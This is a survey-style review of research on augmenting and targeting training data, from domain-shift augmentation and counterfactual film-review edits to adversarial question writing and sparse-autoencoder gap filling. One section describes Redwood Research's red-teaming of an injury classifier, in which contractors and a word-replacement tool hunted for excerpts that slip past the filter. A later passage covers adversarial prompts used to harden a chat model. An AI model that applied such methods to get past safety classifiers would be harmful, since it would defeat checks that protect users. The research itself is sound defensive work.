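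In the simulations, cruder methods also helped when data was scarce. With only 5,000 examples in total, generic augmentation reduced the error because it stopped the model from memorising individual examples. When there were also few sites, removing all site differences worked better than generic augmentation or no augmentation.

### If the person sorts the features wrongly

The theory assumes that the person has put every feature in the right group, but the same formulas can be used to calculate the added error when they haven't. Suppose the five useful attributes matter equally and the person randomises one of them, believing it to be spurious. The model can no longer use that attribute, which adds about 0.18 to the error ($C/5$), and collecting data from more sites does not remove this added error.

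Suppose instead that the person overlooks 100 of the 500 spurious attributes, which leaves 105 attributes in the problem instead of 505. With 50 sites, the lower limit on the excess error falls from 0.82 to 0.48, so even incomplete sorting may help. With more than 105 sites, this limit disappears. Someone who is unsure about a feature and has data from many sites therefore has reason not to randomise it. With few sites, randomising it may be better, as it was when the program pasted animals onto any background.

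The theory also assumes that new sites come from the same population as the training sites. Habitat is a good clue to species as long as animals stay where they usually live. A classifier that relies on it is most likely to misidentify an animal outside its known range, which may be the sighting a conservationist is looking for. Gao and colleagues consider extreme shifts, such as swapping the animals of Kenya and Guatemala, unlikely. Misidentifying a few unusual sightings would barely change average accuracy.

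### Correct examples can increase ordinary error

Augmented data can make a model worse on ordinary inputs even when every label is correct. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in a model with three weights. As in Khani and Ribeiro's example, the model is trained to have the smallest weights that fit its training data.

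Suppose the true weights are (2, 0, 1), and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with the answer 1. The model learns the smallest weights that fit, (0, 0, 1), so its first weight is wrong by 2 and the others are right. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct answer, 2. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (1, 1, 1). The first weight is now wrong by only 1, but the second, which was correct, is also wrong by 1, because the model splits the answer evenly between the first two features when only the first affects it.

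Whether this matters depends on the inputs the model receives. If the features are uncorrelated and have mean squares $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, adding the example changes the average squared error from $4\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2$. With $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 10$, the error rises from 4 to 11. The added example was correct for a rare kind of input, but training on it made predictions worse on a common kind.

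This can't happen if the original and added examples together span the whole space, because the data then determine every weight, or if the average squared error depends equally on mistakes in every direction. In the example, adding (1, 0, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0) would also have been safe and would have corrected the first weight completely. The theory covers linear models without noise, but Raghunathan and colleagues found a similar pattern in neural networks, where the loss of ordinary accuracy shrank as the training set grew.

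The remedy they study, robust self-training, uses unlabelled ordinary inputs. A first model, trained without augmentation, provisionally labels these inputs. A second model then trains on the original labelled data, the altered examples and the provisionally labelled inputs, so it has to learn the new behaviour while staying close to the first model on common inputs. In the example, fitting both training examples while staying as close as possible to the first model's predictions gives weights of about (1.82, 0.18, 1) and an average error of 0.36, lower than either 4 or 11. The researchers prove that robust self-training never increases ordinary error for linear models without noise.

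They also tested it on CIFAR-10 photographs, using 500,000 unlabelled images. In the table, robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on images whose pixels an attacker has changed very slightly to try to fool it.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| With altered images | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| With altered images and robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |

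The effect of training on altered images depends on the kind of alteration. Pixel attacks lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and self-training recovered about half of the loss. Rotated and shifted images instead raised ordinary accuracy from 94.6 to 95.0 per cent, and adding self-training raised it to 95.8 per cent.

### Limiting how a program alters robot movements

Correct examples can also be unhelpful because they demonstrate the wrong behaviour. *Guided Data Augmentation for Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Corrado, Qu and colleagues, 2023) trains robots on a fixed set of recorded movements. A program can move, rotate or mirror a recording to produce another physically possible one, but doing this at random usually turns a recording of a car parking into one of a car driving somewhere else.

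In GuDA, a person writes rules that allow only alterations that show progress towards the goal. For the parking task, the program moves the recording so that the car ends in the parking space, then rotates it so that the car is straight. For a four-legged robot in a maze, the program allows only new positions from which the recorded steps roughly follow the shortest path. The person only needs to know whether the robot is getting closer to the goal, not which leg movements are best.

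In simulation, GuDA almost always did better than the alternatives. In a medium-sized maze, it scored about three times as high as the next best method with each of three learning algorithms. In the smallest maze for the four-legged robot, random alterations did worse than no alterations with all three algorithms, although they covered more of the maze.

In another experiment, a real robot had to dribble a football into a goal. The augmentation started from one recording, in which the robot fumbled the ball and took an indirect route. A person picked out two useful parts, a tight turn towards the ball and the final approach to the goal, and wrote rules for altering them. Each augmentation method produced a million samples. MoCoDA, one of the alternatives, generates data with a learned model of how the robot and ball move.

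| Training | Goals from an easy start | Goals from a hard start |
|---|---|---|
| GuDA | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Random alterations | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| No augmentation | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| MoCoDA | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The program that made the recording | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

With ten attempts each, the difference between eight goals and four could be chance, but seven against none is hard to explain by chance. The result supports the whole procedure, including the person's choice of useful parts, rather than the rules alone. Every new task also needs its own rules. Corrado and colleagues note that the method suits tasks where progress is easy to see and would be difficult to apply to chess, where it is hard to judge whether a sequence of moves is good.

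### Automatic alternatives and generated medical images

Writing an augmentation for each dataset takes expertise, so later researchers have tried to automate it. *D-GAP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. It mixes the strengths of these waves with those of an image from the new site, most strongly at the frequencies that most affect the classifier's predictions, and then blends in some of the other image's pixels. Adding this augmentation to the same training raised scores at the new sites from 31.2 to 36.8 on wildlife, from 91.4 to 96.4 on tumours and from 30.1 to 40.7 on birds.

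Wang and colleagues report that D-GAP equals or beats augmentations designed by experts. However, it needs unlabelled images from the new sites, while the augmentations for iWildCam, Camelyon17 and the bird recordings needed only the training sites. D-GAP therefore replaces the expert's knowledge with data that a team may not have before deploying the model. Blending can also lower accuracy. When the program blended only pixels, accuracy on tumours fell from 91.4 to 69.8 per cent.

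Differences between hospitals still affect large models trained on many slides. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) grouped one such model's embeddings of slides from five hospitals. The groups partly matched the hospitals and had no relation to whether the tissue contained a tumour. After the model was fine-tuned on data from other hospitals, the groups largely matched the tissue type. Across ten models, a robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. The index measures how far biology outweighs the hospital in determining which images have similar embeddings. The abstract reports a 43 per cent gain in performance, but this appears to be based on rankings; the average score on 63 clinical tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6.

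Domain knowledge isn't always necessary. *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025) trained models to outline organs in MRI scans, using general-purpose augmentations that include blending pairs of images. On heart scans from another dataset, the models performed nearly as well as one trained on that dataset. They had more difficulty with the shift between prostate datasets.

Generated images have a more mixed record. For photographs of injuries, *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) found that no generator consistently beat AugMix, which combines simple alterations of real images. *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for generators trained only on the classifier's own training set. Their training data contains no examples of the missing kinds of input, so they have little basis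 for producing them.

A generator is more promising when it brings in outside information. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) describes a medical system whose generator also learned from unlabelled images from the place where the system was to be used, and attributes the system's success to that information. Experts can also provide outside information. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang and others in which generated images of skin diseases were often medically wrong and made diagnosis worse. After the researchers used experts' feedback to correct the images, accuracy improved by 9 to 14 percentage points, depending on how much real data they had.

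## Training on examples written by people

People can write the missing examples themselves instead of giving a program feedback on the ones it generates. This takes longer but lets them choose every word. Between 2019 and 2022, several teams tested this approach on language tasks. Most compared training on the new examples with training on an equal number of ordinary ones. Many experiments with generated data lack this untargeted control. The teams' models are small and old by today's standards, so the differences in scores between training sets matter more than the scores themselves.

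### Reversing the verdict of a film review

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit 2,440 film reviews so that positive reviews became negative and vice versa. They told the editors to keep the text coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Researchers call each edited review a counterfactual because it shows how the review might read if its writer had held the opposite opinion. Counterfactually augmented data is a dataset that includes such edits.

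One reviewer had praised a film called *Election*. An editor made these changes, among others.

| Original | Edited |
|---|---|
| "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| "thoroughly captivating thriller-drama" | "thoroughly mind numbing 'thriller-drama'" |
| "a deep and realistic view" | "a 'deep' and 'realistic' (who are they kidding?) view" |

The title, the genre and most of the wording stay the same, so the opinion is almost the only difference between the two versions. This matters because classifiers also learn words that tend to accompany an opinion without expressing it. In the original data, "romantic" was more common in positive reviews and "horror" in negative ones, and a linear classifier used both words to predict the opinion.

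Suppose ten reviews in a training set mention "horror", eight of them negative and two positive. Editing each one to reverse its sentiment adds eight positive reviews and two negative ones. The word now appears in ten reviews of each kind and no longer predicts sentiment. The editors don't need to know that the classifier relies on genre, as long as they leave the genre unchanged.

The edits therefore add examples that were rare in the original reviews, such as praise for horror films, but they can't cover kinds of film that nobody had reviewed.

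The last edit in the table has a side effect. It leaves "deep" and "realistic" in both a positive and a negative review, so a classifier that counts words and ignores punctuation will learn to give these words less weight, even though they usually express approval.

### Gains on other kinds of review

Kaushik and colleagues trained some classifiers on 1,700 original reviews plus their edited versions, and others on 3,400 original reviews. The table gives accuracy in per cent for BERT, a pretrained language model, and for a linear classifier based on word counts.

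| Test data | BERT, originals only | BERT, with edits | Word counts, originals only | Word counts, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 | 85.1 | 83.7 |
| Edited film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 | 54.3 | 87.3 |
| Amazon product reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 | 74.7 | 77.1 |
| Twitter posts | 79.3 | 82.9 | 61.2 | 66.5 |
| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 | 81.8 | 87.6 |

The last three rows are the best evidence of greater reliability, because the texts come from other sources and nobody edited them. Training with edits helped in 14 of the 15 comparisons in these rows, which cover five kinds of classifier. It lowered BERT's score on ordinary film reviews by 1.7 percentage points.

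The large gains on edited film reviews are less informative because editors with the same instructions wrote both the training and the test edits, and their style is recognisable. BERT classified reviews as edited or original with 77 per cent accuracy.

Each edit took about five minutes, whereas the original reviews already had labels, so a team with plenty of labelled reviews might do better to use more of those. After training on 19,000 original reviews, BERT scored 93.2 per cent on original reviews and 88.3 per cent on edited ones. Adding 1,700 edits raised its accuracy on edited reviews to 93.9 per cent and left its accuracy on original reviews unchanged. Kaushik and colleagues report results on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp only for the smaller training sets, so it is unclear whether the edits still help there when ordinary data is plentiful.

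### Unedited sentence pairs work as well

The same team collected edits for natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) used these edits to train RoBERTa, a successor to BERT.

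Huang and colleagues tested models trained on three different sets of pairs. One set had 8,300 pairs, made up of 1,700 originals and their edits. Another had 8,300 unedited pairs, and the third had only the 1,700 originals. The premises in all three sets describe scenes. The models were tested on MNLI, whose premises come from ten other sources of text.

Adding edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI. But the model trained on 8,300 unedited pairs did just as well, so the benefit seems to come from having more data. Edited pairs also repeat most of the original wording, so the set with edits had 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the unedited set of the same size. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one, in which case there is little reason to pay for edits.

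The model trained with edits did worse than either of the others on a test that adds the phrase "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which doesn't affect the correct answer. Negative words were already more common in contradictions in the original data, and Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened this association. Inserting "no" is an easy way to make one sentence contradict another, and it was among the words editors most often added for this purpose.

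### What editors leave unchanged

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how a correct edit can teach a model to ignore something useful. In their example, the premise is that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis that the two children are eating something follows from this. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the hypothesis now contradicts the premise. The word "two" appears in both versions with opposite answers, so it looks irrelevant, even though changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction.

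They work this out in a linear model. The following version has only three features, which keeps the arithmetic short. The correct answer $y$ is 1 or −1. Features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are real evidence for it, while $x_s$ is spurious and matches the answer only in the training data. Each has random noise with variance 1 around these averages:

$$x_1:\ y\sqrt{a}, \qquad x_2:\ y\sqrt{1-a}, \qquad x_s:\ y$$

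The number $a$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the real evidence that $x_1$ carries. If an editor reverses the answer by subtracting $2y\sqrt{a}$ from $x_1$ alone, then $x_2$ and $x_s$ are uncorrelated with the answer across the original and edited examples combined, and least-squares training gives both a weight of zero.

With $a = 0.25$, training on unlimited data gives the weights below. The last column shows the average squared difference between each model's predictions and those of the model in the middle row, on test data where $x_s$ is no longer related to the answer.

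| Training data | Weight of $x_1$ | Weight of $x_2$ | Weight of $x_s$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Edits to both $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Edits to $x_1$ only | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The incomplete edits remove the spurious feature, as intended, but also remove the stronger of the two real ones. In general, the error is 1/6 without edits and

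$$\frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

with edits to $x_1$ only. Incomplete edits are therefore worse than none when $a$ is below one half. (Joshi and He put this threshold at about 0.77, but the definitions in their paper lead to one half.)

To look for the same effect in real data, they sorted the edits of sentence pairs by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 original pairs and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on several types. The baseline used an equal number of unedited pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

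| Edits in training | Test: words replaced | Test: words inserted | Test: number changed | Test: negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on one narrow type of edit improved accuracy on that type by four or five points and usually lowered it on the others. Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on changed negation by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases did less damage, probably because that category includes many kinds of change. Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, since the standard deviation between training runs was as high as five points.

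With the total held at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as Joshi and He included more types of edit. But collecting more edits from the same kind of crowd didn't add variety fast enough, and above about 2,000 examples, unedited pairs gave better results.

The effect of edits also depends on what the model already knows. BERT scored 60.2 per cent on MNLI with all the edits, about the same as the 59.7 per cent it scored with unedited pairs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on much more text, scored 70.0 per cent with edits and 73.8 without. Joshi and He suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the few examples of a rare feature in ordinary data, so it gains less from edits that emphasise other features. If so, edits of this kind would help today's larger models even less, but none of these studies tested models of that size.

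The mechanism may also explain why edits worked better for film reviews. A long review has many places to express an opinion, and editors chose different ones. When two people edited the same review, their edits overlapped in only about a quarter of the places that either changed. A short hypothesis has few such places, and swapping one word is often enough. However, no experiment varied only the length of the text.

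### Writing questions that fool a model

Editors in these studies never saw a model's answers. In adversarial data collection, a writer sees the model's answer immediately and tries to write inputs that the model gets wrong. Dynabench, the comparison platform in the AdaTest study, was built for this.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers to three groups to test whether questions written to fool a model make good training examples. All the writers read short Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions about each whose answers appeared in the text. One group tried to fool the model BERT, another the model ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. Everyone received the same basic pay, and the first two groups earned a bonus for each question the model got wrong. The study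 took seven months, cost about \$50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first holds only questions that fooled BERT. The second is a random sample of the questions people wrote while trying to fool it, whether or not they succeeded. The third comes from the group that wrote questions without a model. For each passage, all three sets have the same number of questions. The table shows the percentage of questions BERT answered exactly right after training on each set.

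| Test questions | No model shown | Attempts to fool BERT | Successful attempts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 33.6 | 37.7 | 34.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 56.4 | 51.9 | 42.6 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 41.2 | 37.5 | 27.2 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.1 | 30.3 | 23.5 |
| DROP (arithmetic and counting) | 14.6 | 14.4 | 11.5 |

Training on adversarial questions slightly improved performance on other adversarial questions but reduced it elsewhere. On 9 of 12 existing datasets, BERT did significantly better when trained on ordinary questions. RoBERTa showed a similar but milder pattern. Its score on SQuAD was 66.4 after training on ordinary questions and 60.0 after training on questions that had fooled a model. On DROP, whose questions were also collected adversarially, its score rose from 24.4 to 34.1.

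The mix of questions may explain this result. Out of 1,130 held-out questions in each set, "when" began 148 of the ordinary questions, 103 of those written to try to fool BERT, and 50 of those that succeeded. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. BERT was probably good at dates and names, so people who wanted a bonus asked about them less often. More of their questions involved numbers, so the method increased the training set's coverage of those questions and reduced its coverage of others.

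Keeping only the successful attempts made this worse. It may also have concentrated the errors, because a question with the wrong answer marked counts as a success when the model answers correctly. The researchers discarded everything from writers with a high error rate, but some faulty questions may have remained because other workers checked only about a fifth of them. For training, the random sample was almost always better than the successful attempts.

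Mixing adversarial questions with 23,100 original ones reduced the disadvantage on many datasets but didn't remove it. On SQuAD, BERT scored 47.6 per cent when the mixture included successful adversarial questions and 57.0 per cent when it included ordinary questions instead.

### Twenty rounds against a changing model

In that study, the model stayed the same, so writers could keep earning bonuses with a trick that had worked once. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) retrained the model after each of 20 rounds. To make this feasible, they limited the task to ten passages from old books. Writers produced 550 statements per round, and the model had to decide whether each one followed from its passage.

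Two other groups wrote the same number of statements for comparison. One saw a model that never changed, and the other saw no model. After separate workers checked every label, about 7,000 statements remained from each group. The test set contained nearly 1,000 statements that specialists wrote without a model, trying to cover many kinds of reasoning.

Ordinary statements gave the best results for the first four rounds. Accuracy then levelled off with ordinary statements, while adversarial ones continued to help. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements from the changing target got 84.4 per cent right and made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. People scored 93.2 per cent. Adversarial statements cost about twice as much each, but more ordinary ones would probably have added little by that stage.

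Retraining changes which questions the model gets wrong. If a model is weak at arithmetic, writers will ask about numbers until the next round. The retrained model then handles those questions better, so the writers have to find another weakness. A dataset built over 20 rounds can therefore be broader than one built in a single round. The statements support this explanation. Those written against the changing model had about 10 per cent more distinct word pairs than ordinary ones, were less similar to one another and used increasingly complex sentences.

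This can't be the whole explanation, because statements written against the unchanging model also beat ordinary ones after 20 rounds, though by less. The amount of data per passage probably matters too. By then, each passage had about 700 statements, and people who write that many without a challenge are likely to repeat themselves.

The two studies also measured different things. Wallace and colleagues tested new statements about the same ten passages, whereas the question-answering study used datasets with other passages and other kinds of question. On two outside datasets, all three of Wallace's trained models did about as well as the model they started from, so twenty rounds filled gaps within the ten passages but gave no measurable benefit beyond them. Using thousands of passages might give a broader benefit, but it would be expensive, and the study doesn't show how the gains would grow.

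### An injury detector for stories

Average accuracy is the wrong measure if a single failure could be disastrous. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, used a harmless task to stand in for such a case. A language model adds a sentence to a story, and a classifier rejects the sentence if it introduces an injury to a character. A missed injury counts as a catastrophe.

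The classifier first learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts based on fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three ways and added the results to its training data:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts by hand, looking for injuries that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the successful ones, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that still got past the classifier.
- Contractors produced another 4,904 excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. It listed first the words that most reduced the classifier's suspicion.

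People labelled all of the new excerpts. For each one added, the team removed an ordinary excerpt at random, so the training set stayed the same size. Injuries were more common among the new excerpts (21 to 62 per cent) than among the old ones (10 per cent), so some of the benefit could come from having more injuries to learn from.

On 100,033 ordinary continuations, the original and final classifiers each missed two of the 2,447 that contained an injury. Training on the attacks made no visible difference to ordinary reliability, partly because there was almost nothing left to improve. The team had set the classifier to reject any continuation it scored as at least 0.2 per cent likely to contain an injury. This strict threshold, which needs no adversarial examples, accounts for much of the reliability. It also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but readers liked those that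 passed almost as much as unfiltered ones.

The training did make new failures harder to find.

| Average time to find a new failure | Original classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |

The classifier also improved against attackers who didn't use the tool, which is evidence that it hadn't only learned to resist the tool's suggestions. Excerpts that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of its remaining weaknesses existed before the training and the attacks hadn't found them.

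These failures also seemed less blatant. In one excerpt that fooled the original classifier, a character points out that someone's injured hand is their only one. The worst of ten excerpts that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died, because he appeared in the afterlife. However, only one researcher rated the excerpts, ten per classifier. When team members used the tool, they found failures with direct injuries because they searched differently from the contractors. The contractors' times therefore measure how hard the classifier was for them to fool, and a more skilful attacker could be much faster.

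This result falls well short of near-perfect reliability. Contractors using the team's rewriting tool could still find a failure in under half an hour on average. Adversarial training can remove all failures only if the attacks cover every kind of injury a sentence can describe. Nobody had a list of those kinds, so the team couldn't tell what share of them its 18,910 new excerpts covered.

Measuring such low error rates is also difficult. Two misses in 2,447 injuries are consistent with a true rate between about 0.01 and 0.3 per cent, so this test might not detect an improvement even if a training method halved the rate. At two misses per 100,000 continuations, a system that produced 100 million continuations would let through about 2,000 injuries. Ziegler and colleagues suggest using larger models, stronger attacks and statistical methods for estimating rare failures. They expect larger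 models to perform much better but still have failures of the same general kind.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can now produce edits for far less than the 65 cents each that crowd workers earned in 2019. They can also make larger changes, which might avoid the narrowness that Joshi and He describe. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely while keeping some resemblance to the originals. Training on the rewritten reviews improved sentiment classification on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and in some settings worked better than training on human edits.

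People can then check generated examples instead of writing them, though how much this helps seems to depend on the task. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) describes automatically altered image-caption pairs for training a model to match images with captions. Training only on the pairs that human annotators had labelled correctly gave about the same results as training on all of them. Some faulty pairs among thousands probably do little harm when training a matching model, but a test set still needs checking.

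People's judgement matters more when the task is a matter of opinion. In *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (2024), participants labelled generated counterfactuals using their own understanding of each category. These labels were especially useful when the real data had no labels, because they gave the model something to start from. But participants disagreed about how to label emotions, and the researchers measured each model against the final labels of the person who had trained it. A good score therefore means that the model has learned one person's categories, which another user may not share.

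*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trains classifiers on edits that language models wrote in several languages, then tests them on edits by human annotators. On SIB200, a dataset for sorting sentences by topic, the training generally made classifiers more robust. Cross-lingual training with translated edits generally made them less robust, with exceptions such as English on SIB200. Edits that work in one language may therefore reveal little about gaps in another.

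Programs have also taken over some of the attack writing that Redwood's contractors did. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2-chat 7B, a small model from 2023, on automatically generated adversarial prompts preserved its general abilities and made it harder to attack, including with attacks of a different kind from those in its training data. This result is better than the question-answering study's result for human-written questions, but the tasks differ too much to say that programs write better training examples than people do.

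*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that people are still needed to supply high-quality data, since some studies have found that synthetic data makes language models less robust. It would have experts, rather than crowd workers, specify a field's requirements and known risks, then label difficult cases as they come up. Huang and colleagues made a similar suggestion in 2020, that experts guide crowd workers towards particular weaknesses instead of letting them choose the easiest edit.

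## Automatic gap filling with learned features and the decisions left to people

Specifying requirements and labeling difficult cases takes experts time, and four papers from 2026 describe methods that automate most of this work. In each, a program looks for places where the training data is sparse, and a language model writes examples to fill them. This makes sense only if models do worse where their training data is sparse and adding examples there improves their performance.

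### Accuracy and density

Jayaraman and colleagues examined both premises with small language models that solve maths problems. They used MetaMathQA, a set of about 400,000 problems that the models' developers had already trained them on. The position of a problem $t$ comes from the small model itself, which represents each of the problem's $m$ tokens as a vector $v_j$ and gives it a weight $w_j$ for its importance. The program adds up the weighted vectors and reduces the result to two or three dimensions with a projection $R$:

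$$e(t) = R\left(\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j v_j\right)$$

The researchers then compared the number of training problems in each region with the model's average accuracy there and found a correlation of 0.81. The p-value they report corresponds to about 45 regions, and a correlation this strong across that many regions is very unlikely to arise by chance.

Sparsity may not cause the errors. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 problems about percentages and 15 about the odds of drawing particular hands of cards. A model may do worse on the card problems because it has seen few of them or because they are harder, and more examples would mainly help in the first case. To find out which, one can add examples to the sparse region and measure accuracy there again, as Asudeh and colleagues did with records of Hispanic women. After filling gaps, Jayaraman and colleagues report accuracy only for whole benchmarks.

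The researchers also measured the correlation over different regions from those the method fills. They used principal component analysis in three dimensions for the correlation, but chose where to add problems by sliding a window over a t-SNE plot, which can show gaps that the data doesn't have.

### Blending two problems from a sparse window

To fill a sparse window, the program picks two problems from opposite sides of it and averages their weighted vectors token by token:

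$$u_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_j v_j + w'_j v'_j\right)$$

The program pads the shorter problem with zeros, so the fifth token of one problem is mixed with the fifth token of the other, whatever the two words mean. The small model receives the mixed vectors with an instruction to copy out the text they represent. Mistral Large, a more capable model, then uses that text and both original problems to write a new problem and its solution.

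The table shows accuracy in per cent on two sets of test problems, GSM8K and MATH. For the random method, Mistral Large wrote a new problem based on one randomly chosen problem.

| Model and test | No extra training | 500 random | 500 from sparse windows | 4,500 random | 4,500 from sparse windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3, GSM8K | 55.0 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 | 79.0 |
| Granite 3.1, GSM8K | 74.0 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
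| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 35.4 | 35.4 | 62.0 | 72.3 | 74.6 |
| Granite 3, MATH | 18.0 | 22.5 | 24.9 | 24.0 | 28.2 |
| Granite 3.1, MATH | 20.0 | 28.0 | 34.2 | 35.7 | 36.1 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH | 11.0 | 21.4 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

With 4,500 examples, random generation raised accuracy by an average of 16.2 percentage points, and sparse windows added another 2.2. The advantage of sparse windows was larger with 500 examples, but the most striking case, Mistral 7B on GSM8K, is doubtful. Training on 500 random examples left the model's GSM8K score unchanged but nearly doubled its MATH score, so something unrelated to the choice of problems, such as the format of its answers, may have gone wrong. With 1,000 examples, random generation did better than sparse windows in one of the six comparisons (35.7 against 32.1 per cent for Granite 3.1 on MATH).

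The remaining advantage may come from combining two problems rather than from sparsity. One method gave Mistral Large two problems to combine, while the other gave it one to imitate, and combining any two problems may produce more varied or more difficult ones. Randomly chosen pairs with the same instruction would have been a fairer control. Leaving out the blended text would also show whether it contributes anything, since Mistral Large could write an intermediate problem from the two originals alone.

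### Generating examples for missing features

*Less is Enough* looks for gaps among the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder has 65,536 features and describes the internal state halfway through the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. A program chooses the features, whereas Amplio offers similar ones to its users as concepts to add or remove.

For each feature, the program finds the ten pieces of text that activate it most strongly. GPT-4o mini summarizes what they have in common and rates how relevant this is to the task. For example, one feature responds to questions about which bank or house would be easiest to rob, and GPT-4o mini rated it relevant to detecting toxic requests. It rejected a feature that responds only to the word "According".

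The program then needs a standard for what the data should contain. It uses an anchor set, a collection of examples that the researchers take to represent the task. If $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of relevant features that at least one anchor example activates, and $F_{\text{data}}$ is the same for the dataset at hand, then feature activation coverage and the missing features are

$$\mathrm{FAC} = \frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}, \qquad F_{\text{missing}} = F_{\text{anchor}} \setminus F_{\text{data}}$$

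Llama writes a few candidates from the description of each missing feature. The program measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature, and puts the strongest and weakest into a new prompt to show Llama the difference. Llama then writes new examples, and the program keeps only the ones that activate the feature. For the robbery feature, one of these examples is a question about what to steal from a rich neighbour without getting caught.

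For toxicity detection, the anchor set had 8,637 examples, and the program found 214 missing features. The final 200 generated examples had a reported coverage of 81.78 per cent, or 175 of the 214. The test for coverage was easy to pass because any activation above zero counted. With a threshold of 1, coverage fell to 45.8 per cent.

The researchers justify the method with an upper limit on the gap between a model's average loss on the real task, $R_{\text{task}}$, and its average loss on the generated examples it trained on, $\hat{R}_{\text{gen}}$:

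$$|R_{\text{task}} - \hat{R}_{\text{gen}}| \le 2C\,\Delta + |R_{\text{gen}} - \hat{R}_{\text{gen}}|$$

Here $C$ is the largest possible loss, $\Delta$ measures how much the distribution of generated examples differs from that of real ones, and $R_{\text{gen}}$ is the expected loss on new generated examples. Making the generated data more like the real data reduces this limit, but reducing the limit doesn't guarantee a lower loss. Coverage is also a crude measure of likeness, because a dataset with one question about robbery covers that feature as fully as a dataset with only questions about robbery. This hardly mattered for toxicity, where weighting features by how often or how strongly they were active changed the final score by less than one point.

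### What the toxicity comparison separates

The researchers trained Llama on each set of examples and tested it on 2,853 real user requests, about 209 of which human annotators had marked as toxic. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve. A random ranking of the requests would score about 7.

| How the program chose what to generate | Score |
|---|---|
| No generated examples | 38.97 |
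| Thinly populated clusters of embeddings | 45.57 |
| Alpaca, an ordinary prompting method | 50.59 |
| Randomly chosen autoencoder features | 50.61 |
| SynAlign, the best rival method | 58.83 |
| Missing relevant features | 62.60 |

Random features beat embedding clusters by 5 points but did no better than Alpaca, which uses neither clusters nor features. The benefit of features over ordinary generation therefore seems to depend on choosing the right ones.

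The missing features may have beaten random ones by 12 points because they were absent from the data, because they were relevant to toxicity, or both. The researchers don't say that they limited the random choice to relevant features. If they didn't, many of the random features would have been irrelevant, like the one for "According", and a method that chose relevant features without checking for gaps might have done almost as well. A control with relevant features that the data already covers would distinguish between these explanations.

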